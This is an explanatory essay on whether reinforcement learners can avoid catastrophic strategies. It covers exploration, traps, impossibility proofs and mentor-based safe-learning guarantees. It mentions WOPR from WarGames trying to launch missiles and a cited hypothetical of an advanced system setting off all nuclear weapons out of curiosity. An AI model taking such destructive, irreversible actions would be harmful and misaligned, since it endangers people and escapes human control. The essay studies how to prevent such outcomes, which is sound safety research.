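# Can reinforcement learners learn to avoid strategies that lead only to catastrophe?

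## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. It has to try actions, including bad ones, to learn about them. This does no harm in a board game, but it matters a great deal when some actions end in catastrophe, which here means an outcome whose loss no later good performance can make up. The question is whether such a program can learn to avoid strategies that lead only to catastrophe, and how many catastrophes it must go through while learning.

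A familiar fictional example of a machine learning to avoid strategies that lead only to catastrophe is WOPR, the supercomputer in the film *WarGames* (1983). WOPR controls the US military's missile launches, and it continuously runs simulated wars and learns from them. Its designer, Stephen Falken, explains that he wanted computers to practise nuclear war and learn from "mistakes we couldn't afford to make", but that futility was the one lesson he never got across (dialogue as transcribed by the website Movie Mistakes). A teenage hacker starts one of the simulations, thinking it is a computer game, and WOPR, which cannot tell a simulated war from a real one, eventually tries to launch the missiles. Falken and the teenager get it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. WOPR then runs through every nuclear war it has devised, finds no winner in any of them, announces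 that "the only winning move is not to play", and gives up control of the missiles.

In the scene, the machine can fight any number of wars because all of them are simulated, and it can decline to play. It also needs a higher score for not playing than for a draw. If both score 0, a million drawn games of tic-tac-toe give a learner no reason to stop. One of the teenagers in the film gave up tic-tac-toe because it bored her, but a reinforcement learner has no equivalent of boredom unless somebody writes it into the scoring.

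### The vocabulary

The *state* is the situation the learner is in, and an *action* is something it can choose to do there. A *policy* is the rule that says which action to take in each state, and learning means changing the policy. After each action, the learner receives a *reward* from the environment, which is a single number. The learner can influence how much reward it receives, but it cannot change the rule that determines the reward.

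What the learner tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. It matters for catastrophes because they may be far off. A loss of 100 that is fifty steps away counts as a loss of about 0.5 today if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 60 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

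The *value* of a state or an action is the return the learner can expect from it. The environment supplies reward immediately, but the learner has to estimate value from experience. A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It may never discover that its early estimates are wrong, so most learners also use some *exploration*, which means sometimes trying an action that does not look best to see what happens. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the learner picks an action at random with some small probability ε and acts greedily the rest of the time.

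*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains why exploration is dangerous. Badly chosen actions may destroy the agent or leave it in states it cannot get out of, and the common exploration rules, which act at random or treat untried actions optimistically, do nothing to prevent this.

In practice, a *reset* usually solves this problem. Training typically runs in episodes, and a reset returns the learner to a starting state at the end of each one, regardless of what it has done. According to *Leave no Trace* (2017), a robot needs either a hard-coded routine or a person to put it back in place. Resets are easy in simulation but often impractical in the real world. *NeoRL* (2024) points out that they also protect the learner during training by keeping it close to its starting states and away from regions where it would do badly.

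### A worked example

Suppose that in each round the learner may decline, which pays 0, or choose one of $k$ strategies, every one of which pays −100. After a disaster everything starts again. The learner keeps a table with one value for each option, and every entry starts at 0. After each trial it moves the entry part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

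With a learning rate of 0.5, one trial changes a strategy's estimated value from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (−100 − 0) = −50, which is half the true loss. A second trial would lower it to −75 and a third to −87.5, but a greedy learner doesn't need them because it acts only on how the values rank. Declining has a value of 0, which is higher than −50, so the learner never chooses the strategy again.

The other $k - 1$ strategies are still valued at 0, the same as declining. If the learner breaks ties at random, it will try all of them before it settles on declining for good, because declining gives a reward of 0 and so never becomes more highly valued than an untried strategy. With $j$ strategies untried, the next round brings a disaster with probability $j/(j+1)$, and trying all $k$ strategies takes $k + (1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k)$ rounds on average. That is about six rounds for four strategies, with four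 disasters, and about 105 rounds for a hundred strategies, with a hundred disasters.

It does so only if it stays greedy. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 acts at random in a tenth of its rounds. If four of its five options are ruinous strategies, it keeps causing about 80 disasters per thousand rounds, even long after it has nothing left to learn.

The starting values have a surprisingly large effect. If every strategy starts at −1 instead of 0, the greedy learner declines from the first round and no disaster ever happens. But it would also have declined if one of the strategies had been worth +50, because its caution comes from the starting values someone chose, which are the same for good and ruinous strategies.

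*Generalisation*, the use of experience with one action to judge another, could reduce the number of disasters without this blanket refusal. A learner that uses a table does not generalise. One that kept a single shared value for everything that involves launching missiles would drop all $k$ strategies after the first disaster. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a protocol that blocks the learner's catastrophic actions before they take effect and gives it an extreme negative reward instead. When there are infinitely many such actions, they cannot all be listed, so preventing future ones requires generalising across them. Even so, generalising from the learner's own disasters reduces their number from $k$ to 1, not to 0.

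The example is also too forgiving, because a loss of 100 is finite. If another option gave a reward of 1 per round, a hundred rounds would make up for the loss, so it would not be a catastrophe in the sense defined above. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) argues that nearly all of the theory of sequential decisions relies on some assumption that makes mistakes recoverable. Either the rewards are bounded, so that later gains can make up for any single mistake, or the environment resets, or the learner can get from any state to any other. Liaw and Plaut give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

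### Changing the example

Without the option to decline, every available strategy gives a reward of −100. Each entry in the learner's table falls to −50 on the first round of trials, to −75 on the second, and so on until all are close to −100. These estimates are accurate, but they don't help the learner choose because every strategy has the same outcome.

Now put declining back and let ruin depend on somebody else. Two players each choose whether to decline, for 0, or to play. Whoever plays alone earns 10, and if both play, both lose 100. This is a version of the game theorists call Chicken. If the other player plays with probability $q$, playing is worth

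$$10(1 - q) - 100q = 10 - 110q,$$

which is positive as long as $q$ is below 1/11. So playing is no longer ruinous in itself, and experience can point the wrong way. Three rounds in which the other player declines lift the entry for playing from 0 to 8.75, and the learner is then more confident than ever when the collision comes. If the other player is also learning, $q$ moves while the learner is trying to estimate it.

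With one life and no reset, a learner that starts with no knowledge has almost no chance of avoiding disaster. The first disaster ends the run, so the update to −50 never influences a decision. The four ruinous strategies and declining all start with a value of 0, so a learner that breaks ties at random survives one round with probability 1/5 and three rounds with probability 1/125. Its odds don't improve from round to round because declining reveals nothing about the other strategies.

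Research on learning within a single life usually assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *You Only Live Once* (2022), for example, concerns agents that must adapt within one episode, over tens of thousands of steps, and recover from mistakes without help or a reset. The harsher case contains traps, which are states that permanently lower the reward the learner can get. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies such environments, in which the agent is never permanently safe from destruction.

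Liaw and Plaut's model is the formal model closest to the worked example. In each round the learner observes an input and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits, which means carrying out a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. As in the example, abstaining doesn't reveal what reward committing would have brought. The model differs in that committing is sometimes the right choice, so a learner that always abstains forfeits reward (called its *regret*). It also lets the learner assume that committing brings a positive reward on the most familiar input and that similar inputs bring similar rewards. Without the second assumption, the learner could not use what it knows about familiar inputs to judge whether committing is safe on similar ones.

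### What "learn to avoid" can mean

People use the phrase for several different achievements, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for another.

A learner may come to avoid ruin *after many failures*. The greedy learner in the worked example does this, and real systems often do too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), citing earlier work by Saunders and colleagues, reports that DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learner, makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes in training. DQN estimates values with a neural network, and a typical mistake is to jump off a cliff and die. The number of mistakes hardly matters for a video game character, but it would for the review's next example, an advanced system that sets off all nuclear weapons in a burst of curiosity late in its training.

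Avoiding ruin *without any failure* is a much stronger demand, known as the problem of safe exploration. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based test environments, lists several ways to make it precise: the agent must be able to return to a safe state with high probability, or its reward must never fall below a minimum, or it must satisfy some side constraint throughout. All of these are hard to satisfy because an agent still learning about its environment cannot predict what its actions will do. Liaw and Plaut ask how anyone could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In the gridworld for this problem, the agent has to reach a goal without touching water, and the designers supply part of the answer by telling it how far it is from the nearest water. Engineers often go further and hard-code the agent to avoid the danger. According to *Concrete Problems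 in AI Safety*, that works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

Avoidance can also extend to *new situations*. A learner has internalised the lesson if it avoids a ruinous strategy even where it has never seen that strategy fail. The table learner fails this test completely, because it starts again from 0 when given strategy number $k + 1$. *WarGames* is ambiguous about whether WOPR passes. The tic-tac-toe games suggest that WOPR carries an insight about futility from one game to another, which would be impressive generalisation. But WOPR also goes through every war scenario it has before giving up, and such an exhaustive search would let it reach the same conclusion without any insight.

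None of these achievements guarantees the others. A learner that always declines never fails, but it has learned nothing. A learner that has failed a million times may be reliable on the cases it trained on and still fail on slightly different ones.

### Sparse, fixed and constant reward

These words describe different properties of the reward, and the answers differ with them.

A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere and informative only at rare events. If each war in the worked example took fifty moves, with a reward of 0 for the first forty-nine and −100 for the last, the learner would still be penalized, but only at the end of the war, and it would have to work out which of the fifty moves led to the penalty.

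A *fixed* reward comes from a rule that stays the same while the agent learns. The reward would not be fixed if a designer watched the learner go wrong and then changed the scoring. A fixed reward can still be higher for good strategies than for bad ones. The reward in the worked example is fixed, and the learner finds the best option quickly enough if disasters don't matter. The rule is also fixed in the two-player version, although the average reward from playing changes with the other player's behaviour.

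A *constant* reward is the extreme case in which every available strategy earns the same return, as happens in the worked example once declining is no longer an option. The term applies to whole strategies, not single steps. In a standard exercise, a learner moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. Each reward is the same, but the rewards stop when the pole falls. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that collects five rewards and then drops the pole has a return of about 4.1, while one that never drops it has a return of 10. Because the two policies earn different returns, the reward is not constant in this sense.

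## Proofs that trial and error alone cannot guarantee safety

The one-life learner in the worked example was very simple, but results in learning theory are fairly discouraging about whether a better algorithm, which chose its experiments with care, would survive. These results use a measure of how much a learner loses.

*Regret* is the reward a learner forfeits compared with a reference policy. In this section the reference is the best policy for the environment, the one a fully informed player would follow from the start. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ over $T$ steps as

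$$R_T(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

which is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learner. If a learner keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. If it really learns, its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the total grows more slowly than $T$ and the loss per step shrinks towards zero. With a regret of $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the learner loses 100 over the first 10,000 steps (1% of a reward of 1 per step) and 1,000 over the first million (0.1%). A set of environments counts as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in all of them.

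Trial and error alone cannot guarantee safety in an environment that contains traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. Even if the learner does everything right afterwards, it keeps falling further behind the best policy.

### Two mirrored environments

Kosoy's proof that no algorithm can always avoid traps uses two environments and only two actions, *a* and *b*. In the first environment, *a* gives a reward of 1 every time the learner takes it, but taking *b* even once leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in.

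Nothing it can observe before its first action distinguishes them, so it must choose *a* with the same probability $p$ in both. In the first environment it falls into the trap straight away with probability $1-p$, and its regret over $T$ steps is at least about $(1-p)T$. In the second, the regret is at least about $pT$. The worse of the two environments therefore costs it about

$$\max(p,\, 1-p)\cdot T \;\geq\; \frac{T}{2}.$$

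Over a thousand steps, a learner that tosses a coin loses about 500 on average in either environment. One that chooses *a* with probability 0.9 loses about 100 in the first and 900 in the second. No choice of $p$ brings the worse figure below half, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the learner has no information to work from. Discounting doesn't help either, since it only replaces $T$ with $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step.

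The learner learns everything about the environment from its first action, but if it guessed wrong, it can no longer use that knowledge.

Leike gives a similar pair of environments, credited to earlier work by Marcus Hutter, in which one action leads to "heaven" (a reward of 1 forever) and the other to "hell" (0 forever). Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner can neither ignore an untried action nor risk taking it, because it could lead to either heaven or hell.

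The argument rules out a guarantee that a learner without further information will be both safe and useful, but it doesn't rule out safety alone. If the learner could also decline, for a reward of 0, it could do so forever and never enter the trap, though it would forfeit the full $T$ in both environments.

### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Many algorithms nevertheless have proven sublinear regret. Their proofs either exclude the mirrored environments or change what counts as a loss.

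Theorists can exclude them by assuming resets or free movement between states. Leike uses a more general condition, called *recoverability*, which compares two agents. One behaves as badly as possible up to some time and then switches to the best policy, while the other follows the best policy all along. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their expected future rewards after the switch shrinks to zero as the switch gets later. Leike proves that in such environments, given some conditions on how the agent discounts the future, an agent that comes to act optimally in the long run also has sublinear regret. The mirrored environments are not recoverable, because an agent that has taken the wrong action can expect 0 forever, while one that has followed the best policy can expect 1 per step.

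The alternative is to keep the traps but compare the learner's expected reward at each step with what the best policy could earn from the same state, however the learner got there. Suppose the learner enters a trap on its first move. After a thousand steps, its regret is about 1,000 by the ordinary measure but at most about 1 by this one, because from the second step on even the best policy would earn nothing. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in a trap then counts as successful.

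According to Kosoy, algorithms designed for sublinear regret in this weaker sense, over sufficiently general sets of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep a phase of random exploration. This can happen quickly. The ε-greedy learner from the worked example has about 80 disasters per thousand rounds, so without resets its chance of surviving a hundred rounds is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000.

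### Agents that try everything

Perhaps sublinear regret asks too much. A more modest goal is that the agent eventually acts as well as it still can, whatever it has lost on the way. The formal version is *strong asymptotic optimality*. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the agent's expected discounted future reward after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled so that the maximum reward at every step gives a value of 1, and let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of the best policy after the same history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\mu$,

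$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. This includes environments that change over time, that the agent can only partly observe, or that never repeat themselves. An agent in a trap satisfies the condition easily because both values start from the same history.

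Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a theoretical agent of this kind in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. They called it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. The more Inq expects to learn from an experiment, the more likely it is to carry it out. Its probability of exploring approaches zero over time, but an agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the expected number of experiments is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit.

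In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the same three researchers prove that this much exploration is fatal or crippling. Their one assumption about the real environment, called *No Heaven*, is that the agent's value does not approach 1, so the agent never reaches a point where it can expect near-maximal reward forever. The assumption allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many.

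The main step is to show that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button a thousand times without benefit. One of the computable environments behaves exactly like the real one until the 1,001st press, then gives the maximum reward forever. If the robot never presses the button again, it sees the same things in both environments and so acts the same way in both. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin. In the second environment, one more press would raise its value to 1, so the robot isn't acting optimally there. Asymptotic optimality requires it to act optimally in the long run in every computable environment, so it must press again. The same reasoning applies after 1,001 presses or a million. The full lemma covers any computable plan, carried out for any number of steps, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

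Say that an event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. The agent will carry out that plan repeatedly, and the probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For example, if each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand. This proves that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

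For the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is eventually destroyed or reaches a point where it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the latter incapacitation. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But to reach that point, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act, since even a pen can be dangerous. The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction, which could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes.

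A weaker kind of asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap in value over the agent's lifetime shrinks to zero, but this doesn't make the agent safe. Every event either happens or stops being accessible at a regular rate, so opportunities for destruction may still come up, but ever more rarely.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents on a 10×10 grid. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The agents initially assigned equal probability to a trap, a wall, a source of reward and an empty square in each cell, yet they explored until they fell into traps. The experiment illustrates the theorem but adds little to the proof, because it had only 20 simulated runs and the programs, which planned six steps ahead, only approximated the theoretical agents.

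Leike's thesis had already summed up the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

### How far the proofs reach

Taken literally, the theorem sets no limit on when disaster comes, so an agent could satisfy it after a billion uneventful years. It also doesn't establish how likely destruction is compared with inaccessibility, which can be a good outcome. If the event is a missile launch, the theorem is satisfied when engineers permanently disconnect the launch system.

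A more important limit is that the theorem applies to agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and hardly anyone needs such a guarantee. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. He was sensibly giving up asymptotic optimality.

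Agents can give it up too. AIXI is a theoretical agent that assigns some probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward according to those beliefs. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when it judges that further exploration isn't worth the cost. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this time never comes. It also gives a probability of 1/4 to the possibility that the second action pays from the very start. Trying it once at the start is therefore worth

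$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 from always playing safe. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that it will ever pay has now dropped to 1/103, and another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

Since this is less than 0.5, the agent takes only the safe action from then on. If the second action starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will never learn this.

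According to the paper's introduction, its results apply to any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. That seems too broad, because AIXI rules none of them out and may still stop exploring. An agent can treat every computable environment as possible and remain cautious, as long as it isn't guaranteed to do well in all of them.

The proof from mirrored environments has a similar limit, because it is about the worst case. A learner that is 99% sure *a* is the good action will choose *a* and expect to lose only $0.01T$. It still loses everything in the environment where *b* is good, so the proof holds. But the real environment isn't chosen adversarially, and a learner with accurate prior beliefs can do very well in it.

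Those beliefs have to come from somewhere, and bad ones can be as damaging as ignorance. Leike shows that with a suitably "dogmatic" prior, AIXI will follow almost any fixed policy for as long as the policy keeps earning some reward, because it believes that deviating would probably lead to hell. When AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can make it get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The starting values of −1 in the worked example were a crude prior of the same sort.

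Kosoy is more optimistic that good priors are available, because people already have the knowledge for any task they can do. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the machine, since much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. This argument works for surgery or flying a plane, but it is less reassuring for a catastrophe that nobody has lived through, such as a large nuclear war. Where the knowledge does come from experience, other people may have had to fail first.

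Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the problem to raising children. Parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings nearly free of traps, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. They hope the child will eventually be able to tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. In a forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen advises against exploring and suggests having a person or some other trusted entity do it instead.

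Enough experience could be expected to remove the danger if the world had a limited number of states and the learner could always tell which one it was in, because there would be only so many mistakes to make. The red button would have the same odds each time the robot pressed it in the same state, including the 1,001st time, so the robot could learn those odds by pressing it enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that if their result held only in such worlds, one could expect the problem to fade as AI improves, as one might expect of self-driving car crashes. They chose a more general setting because the real world doesn't have this structure. In an example from their 2019 paper, a chatbot never returns to the same state as a conversation goes on. Plaut and colleagues likewise say that an agent in a real environment will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

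Limiting the number of states would not solve the mirrored problem, since each of the mirrored environments has only two. However, an agent that never sees the same state twice can still learn from similar states. To stay safe that way, it has to assume that similar states are about equally dangerous, and it can't test this assumption by trial and error without risking catastrophe.

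## Proofs of what extra information makes safe learning possible

A learner can reliably avoid catastrophe only if it has information that didn't come from its own disasters. Researchers have proved guarantees for learners that can ask a mentor, judge how similar two situations are, or fall back on an option known to be harmless. These proofs also need a stricter standard of success than sublinear regret, because a learner with very low average risk can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

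### Why a low average risk is not enough

Suppose a learner becomes more careful with experience, so that its risk of catastrophe at step $t$ is $0.01/\sqrt{t}$. That is 1% at the first step, 0.1% at the hundredth and 0.01% at the ten-thousandth. The average risk per step tends to zero. But the learner has to survive every step, so its chance of surviving $T$ steps is a product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{t}}\right) \approx e^{-0.02\sqrt{T}}.$$

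The learner's risks of catastrophe add up to about $0.02\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 14% after 10,000 steps and about 2 in a billion after a million, although its average risk per step over the million steps is only 0.002%. Because the total risk grows more slowly than $T$, the learner still succeeds by the usual standard of sublinear regret.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the objective the product of the learner's payoffs across rounds. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. They require this regret to be *subconstant*, meaning that the total, not just the average, tends to zero as $T$ grows.

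A longer run can have a lower total risk, even though risk accumulates, because the learner can adjust its caution from the start to the length of the whole run, $T$. If it keeps its risk at $1/T^{1.5}$ per step, the total is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 1% for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% for a run of a million.

The learner in this model never observes its payoffs, so all its feedback comes from the mentor. Similarly, people in reality see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

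### Delegating when in doubt

Kosoy's solution, *delegative reinforcement learning*, gives the learner one additional action, handing the current decision to a mentor. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the learner had taken it, and the learner observes both the action and what happens next.

The learner starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, all equally probable. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves in it. The learner then repeats these steps:

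1. It draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities. For a fixed number of steps, it tries to follow the policy that would be best if this hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the mentor would sometimes take this action under every one of them, the learner takes it. If the mentor would never take it under at least one, the learner delegates.
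3. After each step, it updates the probabilities and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

If the learner discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the period it takes actions that pass the check in step 2, and delegates when no action passes.

The check relies on the assumption that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so any action the mentor would sometimes take is safe. The mentor must also take the best long-term action in each state with probability greater than some fixed $\varepsilon$. A mentor who meets both conditions can still be quite bad at the task. In an environment without traps, even a mentor who acts at random can qualify, and a learner that always delegated would then do no better than random.

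This lets the learner solve the problem of the two mirrored environments, where one action is good and the other fatal, by delegating once. Whichever action the learner considers first, one of its two hypotheses implies that the mentor would never take it, so the learner delegates. The mentor then takes the good action, which rules out the wrong hypothesis.

The learner has to delegate more often when it has more hypotheses. It delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so it can expect to learn something each time. Kosoy shows that the expected information from one delegation is at least proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$. Since the learner's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

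Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps whose rewards matter to the learner. If the designer lowers $\eta$ at the right rate as $H$ grows, regret grows at most as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations at most as $H^{1/4}$. When $H$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the reward at stake grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on regret by a factor of 1,000, and the bound on delegations by a factor of 10.

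Both bounds also contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. With the other factors set to 1, the regret bound is then lower than the total reward at stake only when $H$ is above $10^{12}$. The learner may do much better, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The learner is also not completely safe. It discards unlikely hypotheses so that it can take calculated risks, and it may discard the true one, after which a fatal action could pass the check. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or about 1% with a hundred hypotheses and $\eta = 0.0001$.

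### Leaving exploration to the mentor

In a complicated world, it is hard to come up with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that agents that try everything are eventually killed or incapacitated. It also describes an alternative called Mentee, which treats every computable environment as possible but leaves all exploration to a mentor.

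The agent has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It uses them to estimate how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for one step, for two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs.

Two results hold with probability 1, provided that Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded and its initial beliefs don't rule out the mentor's true policy. The first is that the probability of deferring tends to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its probability of deferring kept rising above some fixed level, it would eventually learn more than that amount, which is impossible.

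The second result is that Mentee's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what both policies would earn, and it would change its own if the mentor's were better. It can also surpass the mentor. In tests on the 10×10 grid, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor and the three agents that explored for themselves.

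However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it could still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own. The second result would still hold if this happened because, like asymptotic optimality, its comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, even in a trap. Kosoy's bound is stricter because it compares the learner with the best policy from the start of the run.

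### Using similarity to decide when to ask

With a finite number of states, a learner could eventually ask about each of them. With infinitely many, it has to apply the mentor's answers to states the mentor has never seen. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by $n$ numbers, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two states. They then assume *local generalisation*:

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

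Here $\pi(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and $\mu$ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe. If the learner in state $s$ copies the mentor's action from a similar state $s'$, the risk of catastrophe differs from the risk of the mentor's action in $s$ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. With $L = 1$ and a distance of 0.01, copying adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

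The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through a chain of three *reductions*, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one. The chain starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action in every round and is then told whether the prediction was right. The first reduction shows that the algorithm still works with much less feedback, querying the mentor only in randomly chosen rounds.

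The second reduction adds a check for unfamiliar states. Before the learner acts on a prediction, it searches its stored examples for cases in which the mentor took the predicted action. If none is within a threshold distance of the current state, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it, and stores the answer as a new example. It can still predict wrongly in familiar states, but each wrong prediction adds a risk of at most $L$ times the threshold.

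For longer runs, the learner uses a smaller threshold. For a state described by one number ($n = 1$), the table shows how the quantities change, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Length of run | Queries to the mentor | Wrong predictions | Maximum added risk for each | Maximum total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 $L$ | 0.1 $L$ |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 $L$ | 0.01 $L$ |

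The longer run has ten times as many wrong predictions, but each is a hundredth as dangerous, so the total risk falls. The share of rounds with a query also falls, from 10% to 1%.

The third reduction turns a safety guarantee into a reward guarantee. Regret compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so falling into a trap that the mentor avoided can add up to about $T$ to the learner's regret. But if the learner's total additional risk is $\delta$, its expected regret is at most $(T+1)\delta$, which is sublinear because $\delta$ tends to zero. According to Plaut and colleagues, no one had previously proved sublinear regret with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states.

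Safe learning requires more than local generalisation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any learner whose rate of queries tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The learner must therefore also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when nothing dangerous can happen. Local generalisation is still necessary, because without it the problem is impossible even for simple classes.

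The price of the guarantee rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Both regret and queries grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

because the mentor's examples have to cover the whole space of states. Examples spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1 with about ten points, but a ten-dimensional cube with about ten billion. Again without the constants, a learner with $n = 1$ asks in about 3% of rounds over a run of a million steps, while one with $n = 10$ asks in more than half. To bring its rate down to 10%, the second learner would need a run of $10^{22}$ steps. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although a good description of what it shows might need fewer. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could reduce the number of queries.

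### When similarity misleads or the mentor is wrong

Two situations can look alike but differ greatly in risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalisation would fail for a description that simply recorded the size. They answer that the two spots would then not really be similar, and that a better description would place them far apart.

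This defends the assumption but makes the learner's task harder. Somebody has to know about the jump to construct the better description. If nobody does, the learner will treat a dangerous case as familiar. The learner needs only the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant example, not the full description, but the proof assumes that it measures this distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

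The proofs differ in how a mentor's mistakes affect the learner. Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the mentor is good, but they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has about a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 steps. A learner that matches this mentor exactly has the same chance of catastrophe, even though its regret is zero.

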